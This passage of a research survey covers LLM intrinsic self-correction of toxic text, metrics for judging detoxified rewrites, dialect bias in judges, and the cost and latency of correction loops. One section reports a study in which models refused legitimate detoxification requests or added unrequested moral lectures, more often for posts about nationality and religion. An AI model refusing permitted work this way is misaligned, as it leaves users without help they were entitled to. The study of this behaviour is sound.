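Liu, Mao and colleagues argue that intrinsic self-correction is superficial, in that it changes the output without removing much of the toxicity inside the model. Their evidence comes from the same kind of probe, which scored the later layers between about 0.98 and 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

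That difference may be larger than it looks. The scale appears to be 1 minus the cosine similarity with the non-toxic direction, so the two readings correspond to cosines of 0.02 and −0.03. Mistral 7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.016 (1/√4096) of zero. The shift of 0.05 is about three times that. Real activations aren't random, so this is only a rough comparison, but a small difference on this scale doesn't by itself prove that little has changed.

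Their pronoun test also suggests caution. The model was right 63% of the time with a general instruction and 100% of the time when the instruction gave away the answer. Even when every answer was correct, the probe still detected bias in the activations. The finding about the surviving phrase is more useful to developers, because they can check for such phrases by comparing each revision with the text before it.

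### Self-made feedback and another model's feedback

Liu, Qi and colleagues (revised January 2026) compared intrinsic correction with outside feedback, using Mistral-7B for both. The outside critic, DeepSeek's chat model, had to point out toxic content and suggest improvements without writing the new continuation itself. The table gives the average toxicity after the last round.

| What the model received | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
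|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.053 | – |
| General instruction | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Outside feedback | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| General instruction, then outside feedback | 0.026 | 0.032 |

The general instruction lowered toxicity by 19%, and outside feedback lowered it by 58%. Combining the two worked slightly less well than feedback alone, and so did having the model write out its reasoning.

Kamoi and colleagues' objection applies here too. The uncorrected version got a plain request, while the version with the general instruction was asked for non-toxic text from the first round. Some or all of the drop from 0.053 to 0.043 may therefore come from the first prompt. The outside-feedback version started from the plain request, so it didn't have this advantage, but nobody tested whether sampling again would have done as well. The scores were also low to begin with, which leaves little room to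 compare methods.

The same model responded far better to instructions about bias. On BBQ's questions about age, its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 87.0% with a general instruction and to 99.3% when it also reasoned in writing. Ganguli and colleagues' optimism and the weak result on toxicity can therefore both be right, even for one small model. The correct answer to every BBQ question in this test is that the text doesn't give enough information, so the instruction only has to make one of three listed options more likely, whereas reducing toxicity requires writing new text. The effect also depends on the model. On the same age questions, Gemma-7B's accuracy rose from 9% to only 11% with the instruction, and to 43% with reasoning.

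Liu, Qi and colleagues also removed the outside feedback from Mistral-7B's prompt and found that the model's activations hardly changed, so they concluded that it makes poor use of the feedback. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where feedback produced the least toxic text. Perhaps this comparison missed what the feedback did, or perhaps much of the gain came from having the model try again. A test with placebo feedback would help separate these explanations.

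### Correcting without recognising

Liu, Qi and colleagues tested whether a model must recognise a toxic text before it can improve it. They showed a model two continuations it had written for the same prompt in different rounds and asked which was less toxic, with "They are the same" as a third option. They then compared its accuracy with the share of texts that had become less toxic between the first and last rounds. If correction depended on recognition, accuracy should be at least as high as that share.

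It was lower for all the correction methods tested on Mistral-7B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason step by step, wrote increasingly clean continuations over five rounds but became worse at picking the cleaner of two texts. By the fifth round, it chose less accurately than when it saw the two texts without the correction history.

A model can make its output less toxic overall without judging any of its texts. Suppose it writes 1,000 texts, 200 of them toxic, and then replaces all 1,000, following an instruction that makes polite wording more probable. If each replacement has a 5% chance of being toxic, whatever the first text was like, then on average 190 of the 200 toxic texts become harmless and 40 of the 800 harmless ones become toxic. The number of toxic texts falls from 200 to 50.

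In the same example, if a separate critic identified toxic texts perfectly and sent only those 200 for revision, 10 toxic texts would remain instead of 50, because the model would not revise the 800 harmless ones.

The recognition test is harder than its name suggests, however. In the paper's printed pair, one sentence mentions racial profiling and excessive force by police, and the other talks about understanding different perspectives. Most readers would call neither toxic. These models may well recognise open abuse, as small instruction-tuned models did in the ToxiGen test, and still fail to rank two mild sentences. The decline over the rounds could have a similar cause, with less difference to detect as the continuations become cleaner and more alike. A test with only clearly different pairs could check this conjecture.

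### Correction prompts as steering

*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a correction prompt shifts the model's activations along a direction that already separates toxic from non-toxic text. On this account, the model can correct its output without recognizing that it is toxic.

The first experiment tested how well the prompts work. Six models continued 500 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts and then revised their continuations four times. The instruction was to produce "clear, respectful, and non-toxic" text without hate speech, personal attacks or profanity. The toxicity scores are averages from two open classifiers, one of them Detoxify.

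| Model | First text | After 1 revision | After 4 revisions | Perplexity, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.311 | 15.7 to 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 16.3 to 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 18.4 to 27.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 21.9 to 35.0 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 22.1 to 18.1 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.078 | 25.4 to 23.1 |

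Toxicity fell sharply in all six models, and the first revision accounted for 83% to 94% of the drop. Perplexity rose in four of them, although another model rated the revised texts as equally fluent. The first request didn't ask for polite text, so the comparison uses the unfair baseline that Kamoi and colleagues criticise.

Lee and colleagues then calculated two directions. The prompt-induced shift is the average activation over the revised text minus the average over the first text. The steering vector is the average activation for non-toxic prompts minus the average for toxic ones, much like the difference that DESTEIN adds during generation. If the correction prompt works by steering, these directions should be roughly the same.

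If each activation had only two numbers, the first text might average (2, 1) and the revision (1, 3), a shift of (−1, 2). With a steering vector of (−2, 3), the cosine similarity would be (2 + 6) / (√5 × √13), or 0.99. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the similarity is lower. But it was clearly higher than for random directions, which averaged about 0.001, and higher than for a neutral request to be more concise. The result held when the researchers built the steering vector from Jigsaw's comments instead. When they asked for more toxic text, the shift pointed the opposite way, which fits the effect of hostile instructions on Zephyr-7B.

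The final experiment added the average shift directly to the activations while each model answered a plain request. In all six models, this lowered toxicity more than the written instruction did. The comparison favours the shift, because its reported result is the best over several layers and strengths, while the instruction had no such tuning. The experiment shows that moving activations in this direction is enough to reduce toxicity, but it doesn't rule out that a written instruction also works in other ways.

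Steering also helps explain why a small internal change can have a large effect on the score, even though the content may hardly improve. In one of the paper's examples, the narrator punches and kicks somebody, and the text scores 0.975. The revision, which scores 0.001, keeps the punch but turns the kick into the victim's own panicked movement and makes the tone sympathetic.

### Why the results conflict

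The studies differ in several ways at once. The table compares those that measured the toxicity of the output.

| Study | Models | Prompts | Who decides whether to revise | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRITIC without its tool | text-davinci-003, ChatGPT | Non-toxic | The model | Worst of 25 texts | Slightly worse |
| *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust* | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Chosen as challenging | Nobody: it revises every text | Average score | Much better |
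| Liu, Qi and colleagues | Mistral-7B | RealToxicityPrompts | Nobody: it revises every text | Average score | Slightly better |
| Lee and colleagues | Six models, 2.6B to 7B | Toxic | Nobody: it revises every text | Average score | Much better |

Model size can't be the main reason, because the first two rows include versions of the same OpenAI model but show opposite effects. The choice of prompts probably explains some of the variation, because more toxic first outputs leave more room for improvement. But CRITIC's first outputs also left room for improvement, since the version with Perspective cut toxicity sharply on the same kind of prompts.

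CRITIC's tool-free version more likely failed to improve because it relied on the model to judge when its own text needed revision, though this is still conjecture. If every text is revised, the model doesn't need to recognise toxicity.

The measure may also contribute. Suppose 24 of 25 continuations score 0.3 and the other scores 0.4, and after revision 24 score 0.1 and one scores 0.6. The average falls from 0.304 to 0.12, but the highest score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the prompt now counts as toxic. If about 10% of revisions make a text worse, as in the GPT-3.5 test, a method can reduce the average score and still do poorly on the highest score.

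One experiment could test both explanations. It would give the same model the same prompts, ask for polite text from the start, and compare three procedures: revising every text, revising only those the model classifies as toxic, and generating a new text. Reporting both measures for each procedure would show how much the results depend on the choice of measure.

### Newer models

The toxicity studies above used OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 generation or open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The evidence on newer models comes from other tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 on logic puzzles, hard exam questions and word games.

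Revision helped most where a model could check its answer against explicit rules. On logic puzzles of that kind, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so the second pass did not improve its accuracy. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gained little on most tasks. It had fewer errors to correct, and Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while they reason.

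Claude Haiku 4.5 also over-revised in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. When asked to reconsider, it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score dropped from 0.990 to 0.889. No other model did this, and Claude didn't do it on the other tasks.

Toxicity falls somewhere between the puzzles and the word game. A model can check whether a text breaks a ban on swear words, but whether a remark is demeaning is a matter of judgement, and asking the model to reconsider it may change the text without improving it. Developers can test their own model by asking for polite text in the first prompt, requesting one revision of every output, and counting how many toxic texts improved and how many harmless ones changed.

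## Checking that a rewrite is clean and keeps its meaning

A good rewrite is clean, says the same thing as the original and reads well, so a lower toxicity score isn't enough to count a text as improved. Automatic measures exist for all three qualities, but some of them give bad rewrites high scores.

### Three measures and a joint score

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) describes the measures behind the joint score J used earlier. Style accuracy is the share of non-toxic rewrites, or the average probability a classifier gives the non-toxic label. Similarity is how close the embeddings of the original and the rewrite are. Fluency has no standard measure. Some papers use a classifier that recognises grammatical sentences, while the 2024 TextDetox competition used chrF, which counts the short runs of characters a rewrite shares with a human-written one.

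For n rewrites, J is the average of the products:

J = (1/n) × Σ (style accuracy × similarity × fluency)

J multiplies each sentence's scores for cleanness, faithfulness and fluency before averaging across sentences, and this order matters. Suppose a system writes two fluent sentences, one clean but unrelated to its original and the other faithful but still toxic. Both products are zero, so J is zero. Multiplying the averages instead would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, although neither rewrite is usable.

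Papers also combine the parts differently. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* takes the cube root of the product, which turns 0.51 into 0.80. The table applies both versions to invented scores for rewrites of "My neighbour is a bloody idiot who parks across my drive".

| Rewrite | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Product | Cube root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, unchanged | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
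| "Please be kind." | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| "My neighbour is inconsiderate and parks across my drive." | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| "My neighbour is a considerate man who never parks across my drive." | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

"Please be kind" has the best style accuracy, but its low similarity gives it a much lower J than the faithful rewrite. J can be high even when a rewrite reverses the meaning. The sentence in the last row denies the complaint, yet it has the highest J in the table. It shares most of its words with the original, so an embedding model may place the two close together.

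### Why similarity to the original can reward toxicity

A similarity score compares a rewrite with a toxic original, so it can fall because the rewrite lost a fact or because it removed the toxicity, and the score alone doesn't show which. Returning the sentence unchanged scores a perfect 1, and removing a swear word usually lowers the score. Even careful human rewrites differ from their originals in tone. For the French data that Dementieva and colleagues describe, an experienced linguist rewrote 600 comments by hand, and a model judge compared the versions. It found a slight change of tone in 61.6% and reduced emotional intensity in 24.3%, which are changes that detoxification is supposed to produce.

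Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test to separate keeping the content from keeping the wording. For each original, they made one version that was heavily reworded but kept the content, and another that kept most of the wording but contained an error. One error replaced the Brazilian President with "the Brazilian first lady" in the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President". People then rated how well each version kept the content.

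The table shows how closely each measure followed human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The middle column averages five older datasets of ordinary system output on tasks such as simplifying text or making it more formal. The last column covers the 50 detoxification rewrites in the new test.

| Measure of kept meaning | Ordinary output | New detoxification test |
|---|---|---|
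| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| BLEURT (a trained similarity model) | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which style change to expect | 0.64 | 0.72 |

On the older data, similarity measures appear to work as well as a model judge. Pauli and colleagues suggest this is because the good rewrites in those datasets happen to resemble their originals. In the test that separates rewording from errors, cosine similarity and BERTScore have no detectable relation to human judgement, and BLEU gives higher scores to the versions with errors. The researchers designed this test to expose the weakness, and it has only 50 rewrites, so the last column doesn't predict how the measures would do on everyday output. But it does show that a developer can't rely on similarity alone to catch a swapped name or a missing "not".

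Protasov and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by also comparing each rewrite with one written by a person. Their score is 0.4 × similarity to the original + 0.6 × similarity to the human version. Suppose an unchanged copy has a similarity of 1.00 to the original and 0.75 to the human version, while a good rewrite has similarities of 0.75 and 0.95. The copy is 0.25 ahead on similarity to the original, but the rewrite is slightly ahead on the weighted score, with 0.87 against 0.85.

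This remedy needs human rewrites to compare against, which live traffic doesn't have. In five of the nine languages tested, scores based only on similarity to the original agreed better with human ratings. Protasov and colleagues suspect that the raters favoured text that stayed close to the original.

### How well automatic judges match people

Their study used an unusually large set of human ratings. Native speakers had judged 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems, based on 100 toxic sentences in each language. The old J, which used chrF to measure fluency, agreed with these ratings less than either of the new combinations did in all nine languages. This was partly because chrF penalises a good rewrite that uses different words from the human one, so its correlation with human fluency ratings was close to zero in English and four other languages.

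No model judge was best at everything. GPT-4.1 mini judged toxicity well in every language, but the weighted similarity measure beat all the prompted models on meaning in six languages. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the human ratings agreed most closely with people about toxicity in five languages. That result may be too favourable, because the training and test data came from different systems rewriting the same 100 sentences per language, so the judge had been trained on ratings of other rewrites of every test sentence.

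On the main Russian dataset, nearly all the model judges beat the toxicity classifier, but on a second Russian dataset the classifier beat both model judges tested. Developers therefore need to compare a judge with human ratings on their own texts.

The prompt also determines what counts as the same meaning. Protasov and colleagues used a prompt with an example in which calling a political party "a gang of idiots" differs in meaning from saying its members don't know their stuff. A judge that follows this example will reject many rewrites that the human annotators of a detoxification dataset would accept.

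The ranking of detoxification systems can change with the scoring method. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes an entry that ranked first in several languages on the automatic measures. When the organisers rescored every entry with a model trained on human preferences, the entry came third, both for languages with training pairs and for those without. Automatic fluency scores can also mislead. In *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024), a detoxification method scored worse than a rival on the automatic fluency measure, but human readers found its output more fluent.

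### A critic that marks its own work

The worst judge of the rewrites is the critic already used in the rewriting loop. Suppose a model rewrites 1,000 toxic texts and 70% of the rewrites are clean. The critic passes 95% of the clean rewrites and 15% of the toxic ones. It accepts 665 clean texts and 45 toxic ones, so 6.3% of the accepted texts are still toxic. If the developer then measures toxicity with the same critic, it passes all 710 again, and the measured toxicity rate is 0%.

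More rounds of rewriting don't reduce the share of accepted texts that are toxic. If each new attempt has the same 70% chance of being clean, the loop accepts more texts, but 6.3% of them are still toxic. The share is probably higher in later rounds, because the texts that fail the first round tend to be harder to rewrite. If only 40% of the second attempts are clean, 19% of the texts accepted in that round are toxic.

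A separate judge helps, though its raw count is wrong too. Suppose it has the same error rates as the critic but makes its mistakes independently. It flags about 38 of the 45 toxic texts and 33 of the 665 clean ones, which comes to 10.07% of the accepted texts. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can work back to the true figure:

(share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate) = (0.1007 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.063

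If the judge learned from the same data as the critic, it will tend to miss the same texts. Suppose it catches only 9 of the 45. It then flags 5.95% of the accepted texts, and the formula, using the old recall of 85%, gives an estimate of 1.2% instead of 6.3%. To avoid this mistake, the developer has to measure the judge's recall on texts the critic has accepted.

Published work contains many such circular evaluations. Hartmann and colleagues describe one in which researchers labelled training data with Perspective, tested the resulting classifiers against Perspective, and then used Perspective to grade language models built with those labels. Because the same tool supplies both the labels and the scores, a model that reproduces its errors scores well.

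In *LLM in the Loop*, GPT-4o mini both wrote the rewrites and judged whether they were clean and faithful. The researchers compared its toxicity judgments with an open classifier's (Cohen's kappa 0.72) and its meaning judgments with an embedding model's (0.55). But they counted a text as toxic only if the classifier scored it above 0.9, so a rewrite that scored 0.85 counted as clean. Both comparisons were also between automatic tools, so they don't show whether any of the tools agrees with people.

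### What people found in detoxified text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used one tool to select texts and another to score them, then had people score them too. Their filter drew up to four continuations from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and returned the first that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. This lowered toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, from 87% to 31% after toxic prompts and from 44% to 5% after non-toxic ones. The model received no written feedback, so the drop is further evidence that resampling alone can greatly reduce toxicity. The two tools weren't fully independent, because the BERT classifier was trained on comments released by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective.

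At least three people then rated each text in a sample from this filter and several other methods, including models trained only on web pages with low toxicity scores. They judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. Their average ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, confirming the improvement.

Among the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and after the strongest treatments most of these texts were false alarms. This is the base-rate effect again, since false alarms make up a larger share of high scores when fewer texts are toxic. In the output of the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay", so lowering the score further may mostly teach a system to avoid that word.

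Some false alarms arose because the test cut continuations off after 20 tokens, which can split a word and leave something rude, such as "ass" from "assume". The raters were also an imperfect standard, since their agreement was only fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Rewrites that change the claim

A perfect toxicity judge would still pass a clean text that says the opposite of the original. The AEGIS rewrite that changed disabled people from "a burden to society" to "a part of society" is clean and fluent, and shares most of its words with the source. In another example from Park and colleagues, a Korean writer says that some people don't even know what they did wrong and calls them "leftist bastards". The rewrite deletes the whole phrase, which removes the insult but also the only indication of who the people are, whereas "those leftists" would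 have kept that information.

The sentence about disabled people can't be fixed this way, because the claim itself is offensive. "Disabled people cost society more than they contribute" is more polite but still demeans them, and any version that doesn't demean them makes a different claim.

If a person wrote a sentence whose claim is itself toxic, changing the claim attributes to them a view they don't hold. It also hides their prejudice from people who might want to answer it or avoid them. A rewrite would still spare readers the insult, and most would probably prefer it. Protasov and colleagues think detoxification tools should offer suggestions and leave the final choice to the user, and the case for that is strongest here. The tool can decline to rewrite the sentence, explain that the claim is the problem, and let the writer decide what to do.

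If a model produced the sentence, it doesn't express anyone's opinion, so the system can discard it. A summary of somebody else's post should report the post's claim accurately without endorsing it, as in "The post calls disabled people a burden", although a simple critic may flag that sentence as toxic.

Such cases are common among the most toxic sentences. Before the French rewriting began, the organisers used Llama 3.1 70B to classify sentences by whether they could be detoxified. It rejected about half of the sentences with a Perspective score of at least 0.75 and 22% of those between 0.5 and 0.75. These classifications come from only one model, but they suggest that a system working on severe abuse will often have to decline to rewrite it.

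Models can also refuse to detoxify posts about some topics more often than others. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify posts from three English datasets. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, counting answers that complied but added a moral lecture. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as large among the refusals as in the data. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex.

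Im and colleagues count all these refusals as false because the request was legitimate. Some may have been right, since no one could clean up some of the refused posts without changing their meaning. The ratios also don't adjust for how toxic the posts were, and the models tended to refuse the more toxic ones. Even so, a developer who lets the model refuse requests should check which groups' texts it refuses most often.

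### Dialects and minority topics

Detoxification can also damage harmless text by or about minorities. Toxicity classifiers too often flag African-American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods that use such classifiers, or the data behind them, to steer GPT-2. One method generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic, much as a correction loop without feedback would.

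They first measured perplexity on harmless tweets. A rise means the model has become worse at handling that kind of language. With PPLM, a method that adjusts the model's activations during generation, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in mainstream English and 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger settings widened the gap. Without detoxification, perplexity on AAE was about three times as high as on mainstream English versions of the same tweets, and with GeDi at a high setting it was almost 400 times as high.

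Crowdworkers then compared detoxified continuations with those of plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in African American English (AAE) and 50 in mainstream English. The detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style after AAE prompts than after mainstream ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to skewed training data, which also makes classifiers flag identity terms. They argue that AAE speakers may have to switch to mainstream English to get good results.

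These experiments used old models and methods that steer generation, but later tests have found related biases in each part of a modern loop, including the judge. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 models rated text in AAE as more toxic than the same content in standard English. The average difference was small, but the models penalised AAE much more heavily on professional tone. A developer who replaces Perspective with a language model may therefore keep a milder version of the same bias.

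Reward models, which score outputs during training to imitate human preferences, can pass the bias on to a rewriter. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on AAE, and that they steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt was in AAE.

The rewriter may also change the dialect without being told to. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models, and all tended to prefer standard English continuations of AAE text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A model with this preference could easily standardise the grammar when asked to remove one swear word from an AAE post. A toxicity score wouldn't reveal the change, and a fluency classifier trained on standard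 grammar might score the rewrite higher because of it.

Automatic comparisons between groups need human checks too. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their most heavily filtered model with tweets, its toxicity probability as measured by Perspective was 22% for African-American English and 14% for mainstream English. Human raters found no detectable difference, with average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors about as large as the scores. Much of the apparent gap may have come from the classifier.

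Perplexity can also understate a serious loss. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter's acceptance rate never falls below ε, filtering can raise perplexity on a text of n tokens by at most a factor of (1/ε)^(1/n). With ε at 1% and n at 100, the limit is 1.047, so a filter could discard 99% of the texts that mention actresses and raise perplexity by less than 5%. Detecting that loss requires counting how many texts about each group survive.

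### An acceptance procedure

A developer can check a correction loop before release in five steps, with the pass marks set in advance.

1. Choose a judge that neither wrote the rewrites nor acted as the critic, and preferably one trained on different data.
2. Score cleanness, meaning and fluency separately, and accept a rewrite only if it passes all three. For meaning, ask whether the claim, the people it concerns, any negation and all names and numbers are unchanged, and whether the rewrite adds anything. Count refusals and apologies as a separate result.
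3. Have people read a random sample of the texts the loop accepted, next to the originals. If 300 accepted texts contain no toxic ones, the true share is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n). In the example above, where 6.3% were toxic, a sample of that size would contain about 19. A second sample, from texts the judge flagged, shows how many of its alarms are false.
4. Send several hundred harmless texts through the whole loop, including identity terms, dialect, and news or fiction that quotes an insult. Count every needless change, and treat a changed meaning or a standardised dialect as a failure.
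5. Report all these results by language, dialect and the group a text is about. Where possible, use matched texts that say the same thing in two dialects.

The last step needs more data than the others. With 100 texts per group, the difference between failure rates of 22% and 14% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 per group, the standard error falls to 2.7 points, and the same difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

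## What a correction loop costs and when to train it into the model

A correction loop that passes its acceptance tests can still be too slow or too expensive to use, because each rewrite requires another call to a model and each check another call to a critic. Training the model to avoid toxic text moves much of that work before deployment, but the trained models tested so far still produce some toxic text.

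### Counting the calls

Suppose the critic flags a share p of first drafts, each rewrite passes with probability q, and the loop allows at most n rewrites per text. A flagged text always gets a first rewrite. It gets a second only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − q, and a third only if both fail, which has probability (1 − q)². The expected number of rewrites per output is therefore

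p × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹] = p(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / q

The second form follows because multiplying the bracket by q, written as 1 − (1 − q), cancels every term except the initial 1 and a final −(1 − q)ⁿ. A text stays flagged only if all n rewrites fail, so the share still flagged is p(1 − q)ⁿ.

Here are the results for p = 0.2 and q = 0.6.

| Rewrites allowed | Rewrites per output | Still flagged |
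|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.5% |

Extra rounds seem to add little computation because few texts reach them. The critic's workload is larger because it scores every draft and every rewrite, averaging 1.32 checks per output with a limit of four.

These calls differ in cost. Suppose a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads, the prompt has 200 tokens and the answer has 300. A first draft then costs as much as reading 1,700 tokens. A rewrite costs as much as reading 2,800 tokens, because the model also has to read the failed answer and, say, 800 tokens of instructions and examples. A prompted critic that reads the answer and 200 tokens of instructions, then replies with one token, costs as much as reading 505 tokens. With up to four rewrites allowed, rewriting adds 53% to the cost of the first drafts and checking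 adds 39%.

If the critic flags only 1% of drafts, rewriting adds about 3% to the compute, but checking still adds 30%. A developer whose model is rarely toxic will therefore save more by using a critic that needs less compute than by running fewer rounds of rewriting.

### Why later rounds do worse

The formulas assume that every rewrite has the same chance of passing, regardless of earlier failures. In practice, the texts that fail early tend to be the hard ones. Suppose two-thirds of flagged texts are easy, with an 85% chance of passing after each rewrite, and one-third are hard, with a 10% chance. The first rewrite still passes 60% of the time, but after four rewrites 4.4% of all outputs are still flagged, compared with 0.5% under the equal-chance assumption. The loop also uses 0.39 rewrites per output instead of 0.32.

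By the fourth round in this example, almost all the remaining texts are hard and only 11% of rewrites pass, so each success takes about nine rewrites, compared with fewer than two in the first round. Rounds can also affect one another, because a model that sees its failed text may copy it. A developer should record the pass rate for each round and limit the number of rounds based on where that rate drops sharply.

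### One request a second

The calls in a correction loop add up quickly. CRITIC's toxicity test used 1,000 prompts with 25 continuations each, or 25,000 first drafts. Four rounds of correction can require up to 100,000 scores and as many rewrites, or 125,000 scores if the loop also checks the last rewrite. At Perspective's default quota of one request a second, 100,000 scores take about 28 hours and 125,000 take about 35.

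A real run needs fewer rewrites and scores because most texts pass before the last round. If half of the drafts had scored above CRITIC's threshold of 0.10 and 60% of rewrites had passed, the test would have needed about 20,300 rewrites and 45,300 scores, or 13 hours of scoring. Gou and colleagues point out that all their tools were free, but the quota still slowed the scoring.

Developers could request a higher quota, according to Perspective API's guide, but Jigsaw accepted such requests only until February 2026. At one request a second, a live service can make 86,400 checks a day. That is enough for about 65,000 outputs at 1.32 checks each, but only if requests arrive evenly throughout the day and night. A classifier on the developer's own hardware has no quota but needs enough capacity for the busiest hour.

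### Delay

Gou and colleagues write that the delay grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Welleck and colleagues report timings consistent with this on a different task, writing a sentence that contains a given set of words. GPT-2 took 0.20 seconds alone and 0.80 seconds with up to three corrections. Methods without a loop can be even slower, as DExperts was in the replication described earlier.

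Some users also wait much longer than the average. Suppose a draft or rewrite takes 4 seconds and a check takes 0.5. With p = 0.2, q = 0.6 and a limit of four rewrites, the average wait is 6 seconds. Four users in five wait 4.5 seconds, but about one in 80 waits 22.5 seconds.

A developer can shorten the longest wait by requesting all four rewrites at once. In the same example, nobody waits much more than 9 seconds, and the same 0.5% of outputs stay flagged if the attempts are independent. However, the model generates 0.8 rewrites per output instead of 0.32, and no rewrite can use feedback on another one's failure. Since the evidence that feedback beats a fresh attempt is mixed, this is often reasonable for a chatbot. It wastes money on overnight batches, where nobody is waiting.

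### Checking text while it streams

Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. A loop that checks only complete answers would either prevent streaming or let readers see text that the critic later rejects.

*SentGuard* (2026) focuses on when to call the critic. For a 300-token answer with 15 sentences, checking after every token takes 300 calls, checking after every sentence takes 15, and checking at the end takes one. Checking every token can stop a bad answer soonest, but the critic often has to judge fragments such as "He is a complete". A single check at the end has the full context but can't stop a bad answer before it is finished. *SentGuard* checks after every sentence, while the model writes the next one, and the screen shows only sentences that have passed. As long as a check takes less time than writing a sentence, the reader stays about one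 sentence behind.

Frequent checks also give the critic more to read. If each of the 15 checks starts from the beginning of the answer, the critic reads 2,400 tokens in total, eight times the answer's length. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) warns about this repeated work. Its monitor runs alongside the model, reads each new token as it appears and can stop a harmful answer midway.

A guard can also try to predict whether an unfinished answer will turn harmful. Kavumba and Wataoka (2026) trained one to do this in *Predict, Don't React*, using Monte Carlo rollouts, which are sampled continuations of the same partial text. If most of the continuations turn out harmful, the partial text counts as risky even though it contains nothing harmful yet. On streamed output, their 8-billion-parameter guard reached an F1 of 81.9%, compared with 80.4% for a guard of the same size that detects when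 an answer has already become unsafe. The gain is small, and the tests cover harmful content in general rather than toxicity alone. A forecast can also stop an answer that would have stayed harmless.

These guards decide whether to stop, whereas a correction loop also has to repair the text. When output is streamed, the loop can change only what the reader hasn't seen. If the reader has already seen "I know what my neighbour deserves", the loop can still replace the next sentence, "A slap", with "A parking fine". But a critic that checks one sentence at a time may reject the first sentence of "The post calls her an idiot. That was cruel." before the model has written the second, which makes clear that the insult is a quotation. Holding back a whole paragraph is safer for answers that quote or summarise other people's abuse.

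### Privacy

If another company hosts the critic, the loop sends that company every draft, including any names or private details repeated from the user's message. A text that needs four rewrites is sent up to five times. Gou and colleagues recommend anonymising the data and using secure connections. Replacing a person's name with a placeholder should rarely affect a toxicity score, but replacing the name of a group could prevent the critic from detecting an attack on that group.

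A local critic doesn't send the text anywhere, but a loop that saves every version so that it can return the best one still accumulates insults about real people. The developer should delete failed versions after a fixed period, or sooner if nobody needs them for testing.

### When no version passes

People can realistically review every failed text only at low volume, so human review suits a newspaper's comment section better than a busy chatbot. With a million outputs a day, the 0.5% left over in the first example is about 5,100 texts. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes 43 hours of work a day. In the example with easy and hard texts, it takes 365 hours a day.

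AEGIS, the span-guided system from Park and colleagues, includes an optional last step that removes leftover slurs. This step takes little compute, but deleting a word can break the sentence or leave a hostile claim intact, so the critic should score the result again. If the result still fails, the system should withhold it, and a chatbot can show a short fixed message instead.

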